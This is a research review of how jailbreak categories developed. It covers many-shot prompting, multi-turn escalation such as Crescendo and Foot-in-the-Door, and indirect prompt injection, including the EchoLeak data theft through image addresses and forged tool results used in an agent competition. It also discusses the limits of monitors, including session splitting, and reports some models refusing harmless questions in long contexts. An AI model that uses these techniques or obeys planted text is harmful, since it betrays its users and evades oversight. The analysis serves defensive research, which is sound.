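A prompt with more examples is also longer, so the 2024 results could partly reflect length. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by testing Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They made three collections of harmful examples, which needed 128, 512 or 2,048 examples to reach the same length. Success rates depended mainly on the prompt's length in tokens and much less on the number of examples.

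The content of the examples hardly mattered. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. On Llama, even meaningless filler text worked at least as well as harmful examples. This is surprising because a model that simply imitated the behaviour in its context should not answer harmful requests after seeing harmless examples.

These results do not overturn the earlier explanation, because the prompts in Kim and colleagues' main experiments began with a malicious instruction. When the researchers used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, although attack success rose somewhat near the maximum length. The filler may therefore have weakened the models' resistance to the malicious instruction, which was a separate jailbreak, while having little effect by itself.

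Training could also explain part of the difference. Before Llama 3.1 8B's assistant training, harmful examples made it more vulnerable and harmless ones had little effect, as Anil and colleagues would have predicted. After that training, harmful examples became less effective and harmless ones more effective. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, so the model may have learned to resist the known form of the attack while remaining vulnerable to long prompts in general.

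Longer contexts weaken refusal in some models but not others. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks and padded the context with up to 200,000 random tokens. Refusals by xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell from about 80% of tasks to about 40% or less. Refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano rose from about 5% to 40%, and those by GPT-5 stayed very high throughout.

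A fall in refusals does not necessarily mean more harm. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast also failed at harmless tasks that it could do without padding. An agent in that state neither refuses a harmful task nor carries it out. Where refusals rose instead, Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the increase.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) supports that suspicion with a different set of questions, which contain false assumptions. Claude Haiku declined to answer none of them with a 2,000-token context and 89.6% with 128,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 78.8% with 512,000 tokens. Since the questions were misleading but not harmful, this looks more like a general reluctance to answer in long contexts than better safety.

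Long prompts can also defeat the separate classifiers that many developers use to screen text for harmful content. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 of them on unsafe material surrounded by increasing amounts of harmless text. WildGuard-7B caught 86% of the unsafe cases at about 250 tokens and almost none at 32,000. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B declined much less, from 84% to 69%. The classifiers did worse both because the unsafe material made up a smaller share of the text and because length itself reduced their accuracy.

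These studies point to two different problems. The first is in-context learning, in which examples of compliance make further compliance more likely. The second is that very long contexts make safety behaviour less predictable, and the direction of the change depends on the model. The evidence for the first is stronger because several teams have reproduced it on different models. Most attacks with hundreds of examples probably involve both.

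### How current models fare

Recent general jailbreak tests suggest that leading models have improved a great deal. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), attacks on Claude models almost never succeeded, although results for other developers' models varied widely. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale gave unsafe answers to 11.67% of harmful requests even without a jailbreak.

Reasoning before answering also seems to help models resist attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini use more computation on each answer. The success rates of various attacks fell, often towards zero, but there were important exceptions.

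Developers also put filters around their models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examined 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, up to Opus 4.6, and reported that most of them do not get past the classifiers now in use. The strongest attackers can still get past them. These filters are part of the product, not the model, so they do not protect an open model that someone runs on their own computer.

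None of these three results isolates many-shot prompting or shows how its success changes as examples are added. A low success rate could mean that developers have flattened the slope, so each added example helps the attack less, or that they have raised the intercept, so the attack needs a longer prompt than people have tried. The difference matters more than it did in 2024 because some models now accept a million tokens or more.

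### A new category or an old one at a larger scale?

Many-shot prompting arguably belongs in an old category because it is constructed the same way as few-shot attacks. The taxonomies of 2023 already included few-shot attacks, and Anil and colleagues describe their attack as a scaled-up version of them. The power law also has no threshold at which "few" becomes "many". PIAtlas, which sorts attacks by construction, groups many-shot prompting with others that use fabricated conversation turns. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, list in-context learning and susceptibility to role-play among the model weaknesses that attackers exploit. They keep in-context learning separate from multi-turn attacks, which makes sense because the invented dialogue arrives in a single message and the model didn't write its side of it.

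The case for a new category depends on practical differences between the short and long versions of the attack. Anil and colleagues concluded that existing safety training was enough to stop the short version but not the long one. Most models in early 2023 had context windows too small for the long version, so testing them more carefully could not have revealed its strength. The long version also calls for different defences, because a developer has to know whether a defence changes the slope, which is how quickly the attack becomes more effective as examples are added.

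The construction is old, but there was a good practical reason to name the long version separately: larger context windows let attackers use many more examples than the short prompts whose effects were already familiar. A taxonomy can reasonably keep both versions under one heading if it also records the number of examples and the length of the prompt. Without those figures, a tester could try five-example prompts on Claude 2.0, see them all fail, and mark the whole category as safe.

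## How did gradual escalation over several turns become a category of its own?

Unlike many-shot prompting, which relies on a made-up conversation, multi-turn escalation uses a real one in which the model writes its own replies. Some people used the technique within weeks of ChatGPT's release, as the "escalation" tag in Inie and colleagues' interviews shows, but it became a prominent category only after researchers automated it in 2024.

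### Why a conversation can get further than one message

A forbidden request is easiest to recognize when it appears in full in a single message. In a conversation, the attacker can begin with a general question about the subject, which the model has no reason to refuse. The attacker then asks each time for slightly more than the last reply contained, so no single message closely resembles the forbidden request.

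Gradual escalation relies partly on the model's own replies. Once the model has written something related to the attacker's final goal, the attacker can ask it to expand or rewrite one of its points without stating that goal. The Bayesian account of many-shot prompting would also predict some effect, because a model's real cooperation earlier in the conversation is evidence that it will keep cooperating.

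Gradual escalation depends on the system keeping the earlier turns. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of ways to attack and test language models, notes that a model with no conversation history, or a short context window, resists it better.

### Crescendo turns escalation into a procedure

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) named the best-known version of the attack Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The three Microsoft researchers first tested it by hand on seven chat systems and models, making up to four attempts at each of ten forbidden tasks. It worked in 69 of the 70 pairings of a system or model with a task, although a separate filter later caught the output in two of them.

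They then looked at what each turn contributed, using Llama 2 (70B) and a three-message conversation meant to produce a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked a broad question about swearing, the second asked a narrower question about the word, and the third requested the paragraph. They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would open with "Sure" instead of "I", which usually begins a refusal. The second message had a 36.2% chance of success by itself and 99.99% after the first. The third had a 17.3% chance after the second alone and 99.9% after both.

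The third message referred to the word as "it". When the researchers kept the same history but named the word in the request, the chance of success fell below 1%. Both conversations were equally long, so length cannot explain the difference. The attack worked because the earlier turns let the attacker avoid stating the request. However, this is only one example, on one model and with a mild goal.

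Crescendomation, the researchers' automated version, uses GPT-4 to write each message based on the target's last reply. If the target refuses, the tool deletes that exchange from the target's history and tries another wording, up to ten times. The attacking model keeps a record of what failed.

The researchers ran the tool ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks. On GPT-4, 56.2% of attempts succeeded, and 49 of the 50 tasks succeeded at least once. Many-shot prompting succeeded in 37% of attempts and at least once on 43 tasks. PAIR, a program that repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, succeeded in 40% of attempts and at least once on 38 tasks. The researchers gave each attack ten runs per task but did not equalize the number of messages within a run.

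Crescendomation also offered a way around the lack of fixed text that had kept escalation out of the 2023 taxonomies. Russinovich and colleagues proposed that testers run the tool instead of relying on a dataset of finished attacks. Once escalation was a procedure, other researchers could repeat it, compare it with other attacks and list it by name.

### Human attackers against defences built for single messages

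Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested whether defences that stopped automated single-turn attacks would also stop people. They hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface. Up to three people independently tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o had to confirm each success.

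The table gives the share of the 240 requests that each side got the model to answer. In the automated column, a request counts as answered if any of six attacks succeeded on it.

| Defence | People, with as many turns as they liked | Automated single-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from its developers' own tests) |

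CYGNET did better than RR against the automated attacks but worse against human attackers. A developer who chose between them based on the automated results would have picked the one that was weaker against human attackers.

The gap does not measure the effect of extra turns alone, because the human and automated attacks differed in other ways. The people could improvise, send any number of messages within their time limit and adjust the randomness of the model's replies, while some of the automated attacks could use the model's gradients. Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison and suggest limiting red-teamers to a single turn in future work. They found that 91.6% of the successful conversations took more than one turn, but that doesn't mean the extra turns were necessary.

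Later work helps to separate the effect of human attackers from the effect of multiple turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that an automated Crescendo attack succeeded against a model with circuit breakers, the family of defences that RR belongs to, so a multi-turn attack can get past such defences without a human improvising it.

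The red-teamers also labelled each success with its main tactic, from a list that the company Scale AI had built up over dozens of commercial projects:

- Direct request: asking openly.
- Echoing: having the model repeat, confirm or expand a harmful statement.
- Hidden intention streamline: a series of turns that seem harmless separately but add up to a harmful request.
- Injection: supplying a specific input to get a particular result. This is a looser meaning than prompt injection.
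- Obfuscation: burying the harmful content in symbols, synonyms or other material.
- Output format: asking for a particular style or layout.
- Request framing: giving the request a fictional, urgent or emotional setting.

Of the seven categories in this dataset of multi-turn jailbreaks, only "hidden intention streamline" needs several turns, and the researchers say it most resembles Crescendo. The other six describe familiar constructions that the attackers happened to use within a conversation, and they would fit easily into a taxonomy from 2023.

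### A taxonomy of conversations

By August 2026, there were enough multi-turn attacks to need their own taxonomy. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 methods. It analyzes each interaction as a whole and sorts the methods by how the attacker organizes a harmful aim across it.

They describe every multi-turn attack as a version of the same loop. The attacker wants a forbidden output, T, and may have several conversations open, numbered k. At each turn t:

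1. The attacker updates the strategy, σₜ, using everything learned so far.
2. In each conversation, the attacker writes a message, qₖₜ, based on T, the strategy and that conversation's history, Hₖ.
3. The model replies with rₖₜ. It sees only the new message and Hₖ, not the other conversations.
4. The message and reply become part of Hₖ. The attacker may also update a set of notes, S, shared between conversations.
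5. The attacker puts together a candidate output from the replies, and a judge scores it against T. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold within N turns.

A simple escalation uses one conversation and no shared notes. More elaborate attacks use more of the loop, and each of the taxonomy's four dimensions covers a different part of it. The counts below total the labels that the researchers gave to the 45 methods, and a method can have more than one label.

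| Dimension | What the attacker organizes | Part of the loop | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | The content and order of messages, so that earlier turns make later ones seem acceptable | q | 40 |
| Strategy refinement | The plan of attack, which may follow a fixed schedule or change with the model's replies | σ | 32 |
| Trajectory branching | Several related conversations, with results from one guiding the others | H, for several k | 8 |
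| Session splitting | Pieces of the goal, sent to isolated sessions and combined elsewhere | T | 3 |

The first two dimensions overlap heavily, and 28 methods, including Crescendo, have both labels. Dialogue escalation applies to nearly every method, so it does little to distinguish them. "Pretending" had the same problem in the 2023 taxonomy of JailbreakChat prompts. The rarer labels are more informative. Two reviewers working independently agreed on the labels for 40 of the 45 methods, so the definitions are at least usable.

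The researchers left out single prompts that contain invented dialogue, which excludes many-shot prompting, and attacks that reduce a conversation to one request. These limits are reasonable for a taxonomy of interactions, but they mean the collection can't show whether a conversation is necessary.

### Does organization matter, or only the number of tries?

A longer attack gives the attacker more chances and fills the context with more text. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested whether the way an attacker organizes the conversation has any effect beyond these two. On 100 harmful requests, they compared an escalation attack called Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) with two simpler approaches: asking for the harmful content outright, and rephrasing the request after each refusal, up to ten times in the same conversation. The figures are the share of requests that the model answered at least once.

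| Target model | Asked outright | Rephrased in the same conversation | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Rephrasing barely helped, while escalation made a large difference on every model. But the comparison puts rephrasing at a disadvantage, because those conversations fill up with refusals. Some of the 2024 red-teamers reported that once LAT had begun refusing, it was very difficult to get it to comply again. The experiment did not test opening a new chat for every attempt, which would avoid this problem.

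In a second experiment, the researchers asked seven models a series of preliminary questions before each of 50 harmful requests. The questions grew steadily more malicious, stayed mild throughout, or came in random order. On Llama-3, the steady increase succeeded on 82% of requests, compared with 46% for mild questions and 48% for random order. This is the clearest evidence that how the questions are organized matters.

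The results on the other models are weaker evidence for this. On both Vicuna models, mild questions worked exactly as well as escalating ones, and on Mistral, random order worked exactly as well as a steady increase. On Gemma 2, the steady increase succeeded on 72% of requests and random order on 66%, a difference of three requests. For some models, a friendly conversation history seems to be enough for the attack to work.

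The best pace of escalation also varied by model. Equal steps had a success rate of 68% on Llama-3 and 100% on Qwen2, while a schedule with its largest step at the end reached 96% on Llama-3 but only 28% on Qwen2. Equal steps had the best average, but an attacker who adapts to the model can do better. In a further test limited to seven turns, success on GPT-4o rose from 54% with a fixed plan to 64% with a program choosing among plans, and to 82% with a language model planning each move. Each upgrade changed several parts of the attack at once, so it is hard to tell which part helped.

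Li, Wulianghai and colleagues cautiously conclude that organization contributes something beyond accumulated context. They did not run experiments on branching or session splitting, for which they found no suitable software.

Several other studies raise doubts about whether the conversation itself matters. *M2S* (2025) compressed multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, which did about as well as the originals and sometimes better. If the back-and-forth were essential, removing it should have made the attacks much weaker.

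*Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) found a smaller advantage for conversation. It tested an attack that breaks a harmful question into fragments, which were sent over several turns, all at once, or in one message laid out like a conversation, with typical model replies included. Real turns worked best on almost every model. The imitation conversation came second, and sending everything at once still worked fairly often.

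Some attacks described as multi-turn hardly use their later turns. In *PsychJail* (2026), an attacking model had up to five turns, but its median success came on the first. Its training rewarded earlier success more, so this result is weak evidence about attacks designed to build up slowly. But it shows that a results table can include a success as "multi-turn" even when the attack needed only one message.

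Multi-turn attacks can also succeed more often simply because they get more attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% with a single turn and 86% within five turns. Five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance, would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Five real attempts would probably do worse than that, because some requests are harder than others and the attempts are therefore not independent. Still, comparing one attempt with five cannot show how much of the gain came from escalation.

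*MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to a fair test by using the same harmful aims for single-turn and multi-turn attacks and counting only one attempt. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and their success rate increased with the number of turns. But a separate program wrote the single-turn prompts, so part of the gap could be due to differences in how well the prompts were written.

These findings would fit together if a conversation mainly helps an attacker discover what works. The attacker reads each reply, adjusts, and ends up with a sequence that may later work as a single message. Compression starts from a sequence someone has already found, so it doesn't test the search for one. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this explanation in *MT-JailBench*. They swapped parts between five multi-turn attacks and found that the method of writing messages accounted for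 most of the variation in success. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message after seeing the last reply.

A good test of whether escalation itself helps would give a single-turn and a multi-turn attacker the same judge and the same number of messages to the target. The single-turn attacker would read every reply but start a new chat each time. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses roughly this set-up. It allows multi-turn attacks five turns and PAIR five queries, and the target doesn't see PAIR's earlier attempts. If fresh attempts did equally well across many models, escalation would mostly be a way of getting more chances. A second test could replay successful conversations as single messages, including the model's replies. If the real conversations still did better, the difference would have to come from the turn structure.

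There is currently fairly good evidence that attackers benefit from reading replies and adapting to them, but much weaker evidence that the harmful text must arrive over several turns. Multi-turn escalation is therefore easier to defend as a category of delivery or search than as a new construction.

### Why success rates from different studies don't compare

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much published results depend on the test conditions. They ran the five attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 messages to the target, then with a common limit of ten messages and no restarts. Separately, they compared each attack's own judge with a stricter standard that required three judges to agree. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded on GPT-4o.

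| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Common budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Common budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo went from fourth place to first. ActorBreaker lost the most from the smaller budget because it relies on switching between many approaches, while FITD lost the most from the stricter judging. This matters for the 2026 systematization because its largest effect came from FITD. It compared escalation with rephrasing using the same judge throughout, so the direction of the result may well hold, but 71% on GPT-4o is not a reliable estimate of how often FITD produces a complete harmful answer.

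Studies also differ in how they count success. In a single experiment on GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of attempts, and it succeeded at least once in ten runs on 98% of tasks. An attack that worked on 20% of independent attempts would succeed at least once in ten about 89% of the time.

The name Crescendo now also covers several different procedures, unlike GCG, which was a single attack with 29 names. The original Crescendo tool allowed ten rounds and ten rephrasings. *PsychoPass* (2026) allowed eight turns and two rephrasings, and counted a success when a judge's score reached 0.8 out of 1. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) used four scripted turns followed by a multiple-choice question to test whether a model still had knowledge that developers had tried to remove, so it counted a correct answer, rather than a harmful essay, as a success.

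Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, list six things that a safety test should report:

- what counts as harmful;
- what the attacker can see and change;
- how many attempts the attacker gets and when they stop;
- how the judge treats refusals and partial answers;
- how much the defence interferes with harmless use;
- the exact model version, settings and tools.

Counting attempts takes particular care in multi-turn attacks, because a study can report "ten turns" without including retries within a turn, deleted refusals or new conversations, each of which gives the attacker another chance.

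### What a defender has to see

Whatever makes these attacks succeed, they change what a defender has to monitor. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues call this the observation scope, meaning how much of the interaction a monitor must see before the harmful aim becomes apparent. They distinguish three levels:

- At turn level, the monitor checks one message or reply with its immediate context.
- At session level, it checks a whole conversation.
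- At cross-session level, it links several conversations or branches.

Of the 45 methods, 6 are labelled as detectable from a single turn, 28 only from the full session, and 11 only from linked sessions or branches. These labels are judgements about how the attacks work, not results from running detectors on them.

In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security company Zscaler built a detector that classifies whole conversations. They trained it to summarize each turn and then look for patterns across the summaries, such as escalation or a return to a topic the model had refused. It can also refer back to any turn's original wording. On 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were jailbreaks. Performance fell significantly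 when the researchers used a simple average in place of the part that compares turns.

The strongest reason to keep gradual escalation as a separate category is that a company that checks each message on its own could block every item on a list of single-turn jailbreaks and still miss an escalation. Compressing the conversation into one message would let a turn-level filter check the whole aim at once, but it wouldn't guarantee detection. *M2S* found that its compressed prompts also got past specialized guard models.

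A detector that covers more turns may cover less of each one. Hu and colleagues' detector keeps only the latest 24 turns and at most 256 tokens from each. These limits suit ordinary chat, but the detector would discard nearly all of a long many-shot prompt.

Session splitting is even harder to detect because each conversation may contain nothing objectionable. A monitor would have to recognize that separate sessions serve the same goal, even though the attacker combines the results somewhere else. It can update its risk estimate as linked messages arrive, without waiting for every session to end. But it first needs a way to link them, and an attacker could spread the sessions across different accounts or different companies' models.

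## What changed when the attack came from a document instead of the user?

In many-shot prompting and gradual escalation, the attacker is the person using the chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker need not be the user. Companies were then starting to connect language models to search engines and email.

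### How planted text reaches the model

Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as three parts:

**C = (s, u, d)**

- s is the system prompt.
- u is the user's message.
- d is a set of data segments, such as retrieved documents, web pages and the results of tool calls.

A model working as intended follows the instructions in s and u and treats d only as material to work on. The attacker's text, x, goes into u in a direct injection and into d in an indirect one. Either way, the attacker wants the x most likely to produce a response that serves their aim and violates the application's rules or the user's intent.

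Suppose an employee uses an email assistant to keep up with messages:

1. The attacker sends the employee an email that contains instructions.
2. The employee asks the assistant to summarize the morning's email. This request is u, and it is entirely innocent.
3. The application fetches the emails and adds them to the context as d.
4. The model processes s, u and d as one sequence and treats a sentence in the attacker's email as an instruction.
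5. The model acts on it, perhaps by leaving another email out of the summary or, if it has the tools, by sending information to the attacker.

Greshake and colleagues describe several ways to deliver the text. An attacker can leave it on a web page or in a code library for a model to retrieve, or send it by email. The attacker can also hide it in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. In a borderline case, the attacker tricks a user into copying the text from a website and pasting it into a chatbot. The text arrives in the user input u, as in a direct injection, but a third party wrote it and the user is the victim.

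The researchers tried the attack on applications they had built, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat, and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. In one Bing Chat session, the planted text contained an instruction to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but no steps for doing so. A researcher played a journalist who wanted a weather forecast. The chatbot gave the forecast, then asked in turn about the journalist's plans, their work, and whether they wrote under a pen name.

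These demonstrations show that the attack was possible but not how often it worked. The injections against GitHub Copilot were much less effective inside larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues built their test applications before Bing Chat and similar products came out, guessing at what companies might soon offer. The attack category depended on a system feature that researchers could foresee, so the taxonomy did not simply follow released systems.

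### The user becomes the victim

In an ordinary jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In an indirect injection, a third party attacks through a document the model reads, and the user, who usually wants something harmless, is the victim. A provider can warn or suspend someone who keeps typing jailbreaks, but suspending the victim of an injection would not stop the attacker.

How a jailbreak is delivered can also decide whether it works. In tests by Greshake and colleagues, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a jailbreak, but a jailbreak placed in outside content worked. A filter deleted answers that clearly broke the rules, sometimes halfway through, but the model stayed in its jailbroken character for later questions.

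In a list of persuasive prompts, such as the ten patterns from JailbreakChat, a role-play prompt hidden in a web page would still count as role-play. The list would not cover whether the application is likely to retrieve the page, what private data the model can see, or how that data could get out.

Greshake and colleagues sorted attacks by threat rather than by technique, because they expected techniques to change. Their categories, adapted from computer security, were information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and availability. They also described delivery methods and possible targets, which include particular people, the general public and automated systems.

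Their "availability" heading came three years before Iyer and colleagues added the Service Disruption category in 2026. But sorting by threat has the opposite weakness to a list of prompts, because it puts two attacks with the same wording in different categories if one steals data and the other spreads a false story.

### Why models obey text that has no authority

Developers have responded by ranking the channels through which a model receives text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, assigns every instruction a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

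| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody else can override |
| System | Other rules from OpenAI, including those in its system messages |
| Developer | Instructions from whoever built the application |
| User | Instructions from the end user |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text |

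The ranking gives another way to distinguish the two kinds of attack. According to Damianakis and Psounis, jailbreaks target the top tier, while an injection makes lower-ranked text override a higher-ranked instruction somewhere below that tier. A user who asks for help making a bomb, an example in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, is asking for something the fixed rules in the top tier forbid. When an email changes what an assistant does for its user, text from the lowest tier has overridden the user's instructions.

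The labels in OpenAI's Model Spec have changed more than its rule on instructions found in tool results and attached files. The first version, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already told models to treat such instructions as information, and its ranking of authority ended with "Tool". The next version's ranking ended with "Untrusted Text", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, and the October 2025 version's ends with "No Authority". Other companies' rankings are broadly similar, although Damianakis and Psounis found that they differ on how far a model should trust its own earlier messages.

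Text with no authority can still influence a model because the model has to learn the ranking, just as it learns to refuse. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the document. The application labels each message with its source, but the model has to learn what those labels mean, and an attacker can format planted text to look as though it came from a higher level.

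The application can also obscure the ranking of instructions before they reach the model. OpenAI says the user role covers both end users' input and any other data a developer wants to provide. If a developer pastes a document into a user message without marking it as a quotation, the document's instructions look like the user's own.

Some tasks require the model to follow instructions in a document, so OpenAI also lets a higher-level instruction delegate authority to lower-level text. The model then has to judge whether the user delegated that authority, and how much. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, accordingly describes the attack as a problem that developers cannot solve permanently.

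### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. Copilot answers employees' questions using their organization's emails, files and chats. Only employees can use it, so the attacker couldn't type a prompt.

Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The email sat in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved it along with internal material. The instructions planted in the email then made Copilot put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

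Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email, which read like instructions to the employee. The attack also had to bypass controls on links and images that were unrelated to the model's safety training. A taxonomy of persuasive wording would cover only a small part of this attack, and probably the least distinctive part.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

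*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack it is named after as the first known case of a prompt injection being weaponized to steal data from a production AI system. That claim is too strong if it means a real theft, because only researchers are known to have carried out the attack. Willison (2025) adds that a dozen products had already had similar flaws. Ravia makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used product to require no particular action from the victim. On that reading, EchoLeak was an important step from demonstration to practice, but it is not evidence that criminals were using such attacks.

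### What people have planted on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections that people had published. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches to remove tutorials, news stories and other harmless uses. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million.

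Website operators, rather than outsiders trying to hijack someone's assistant, had placed 80.6% of these injections on their own sites. Only 1.8% were in comments and similar posts by users. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, each of which the researchers sorted under one or more objectives.

| Objective | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
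| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The main targets were programs that collect data from websites. In many of these cases, the person planting the text is defending a site, and the nominal victim is a company copying its contents. The attacker and victim therefore changed twice, from a user attacking a developer's rules to a stranger attacking a user, and then to a publisher obstructing a data-collection program.

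The count also depends heavily on whether the unit is a page, a host (roughly, a website) or a template. One template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, while another appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injections vary more in their aims than in their form, since 99% are direct attempts to replace the model's task. This result is partly due to their method of searching for known phrases, many of which are commands to disregard instructions. The search could easily have missed an email like the one in EchoLeak, which read like an ordinary message to an employee. Early jailbreak collections had the same problem when they gathered only prompts that people had shared as finished texts.

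Models rarely followed the planted instructions. In 5,200 trials with 13 models summarizing web pages, compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from the main text.

Google ran its own search of Common Crawl for injections, using known phrases to find candidates, Gemini to classify them and people to check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, requests for AI systems to stay away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The number of injections it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

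Google published this percentage without the underlying counts, so the rise could represent very few pages. It also described the attempts as unsophisticated and found little sign that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Both searches left out private email, where EchoLeak would have taken place, and Google's covered little social media. The searches are decent evidence that people now plant injections on the public web, but weak evidence about how often anyone steals anything this way.

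### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Competitions measure what skilled attackers can do, whether or not anyone is doing it yet. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan held with AI developers and government institutes. The competition had 464 participants and 13 models.

Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails or fixing a bug. Participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a file, and had to use it to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. This requirement makes sense only when the user is the victim, since someone jailbreaking a chatbot has no reason to hide the result from themselves.

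Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models look much more vulnerable when measured by scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37. The results exclude the four scenarios from a trial round.

| Type of agent | Example of planted text | Successful attempts |
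|---|---|---|
| Uses tools such as email or shopping services | A product review | 4.82% |
| Operates a computer through its screen | An advertisement beside a web form | 3.13% |
| Writes and runs code | A comment in a project file | 2.51% |

Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages a real attacker often lacks. The organizers also asked for developers' separate filters to be switched off, and most models ran without reasoning before they answered. However, participants could not adapt an attack over several turns of the agent's work.

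The organizers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. No attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. A test set built from attacks on weak models could therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

To sort the strategies, the researchers had a language model label each submission with up to eight tactics, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters. Another model reduced the clusters to a short list, which the researchers checked by hand before settling on 27 strategies. The average attempt used about four of them.

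Many of the attack strategies would have looked familiar in 2023, including fictional settings, claims of authority, encoded text and emotional appeals. Others imitate parts of an agent's context, such as forged tool results, fake error messages and invented reasoning. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, but most strategies fell between 3% and 4%. Attempts usually combined several strategies, so these small differences are weak evidence of what any one of them contributes.

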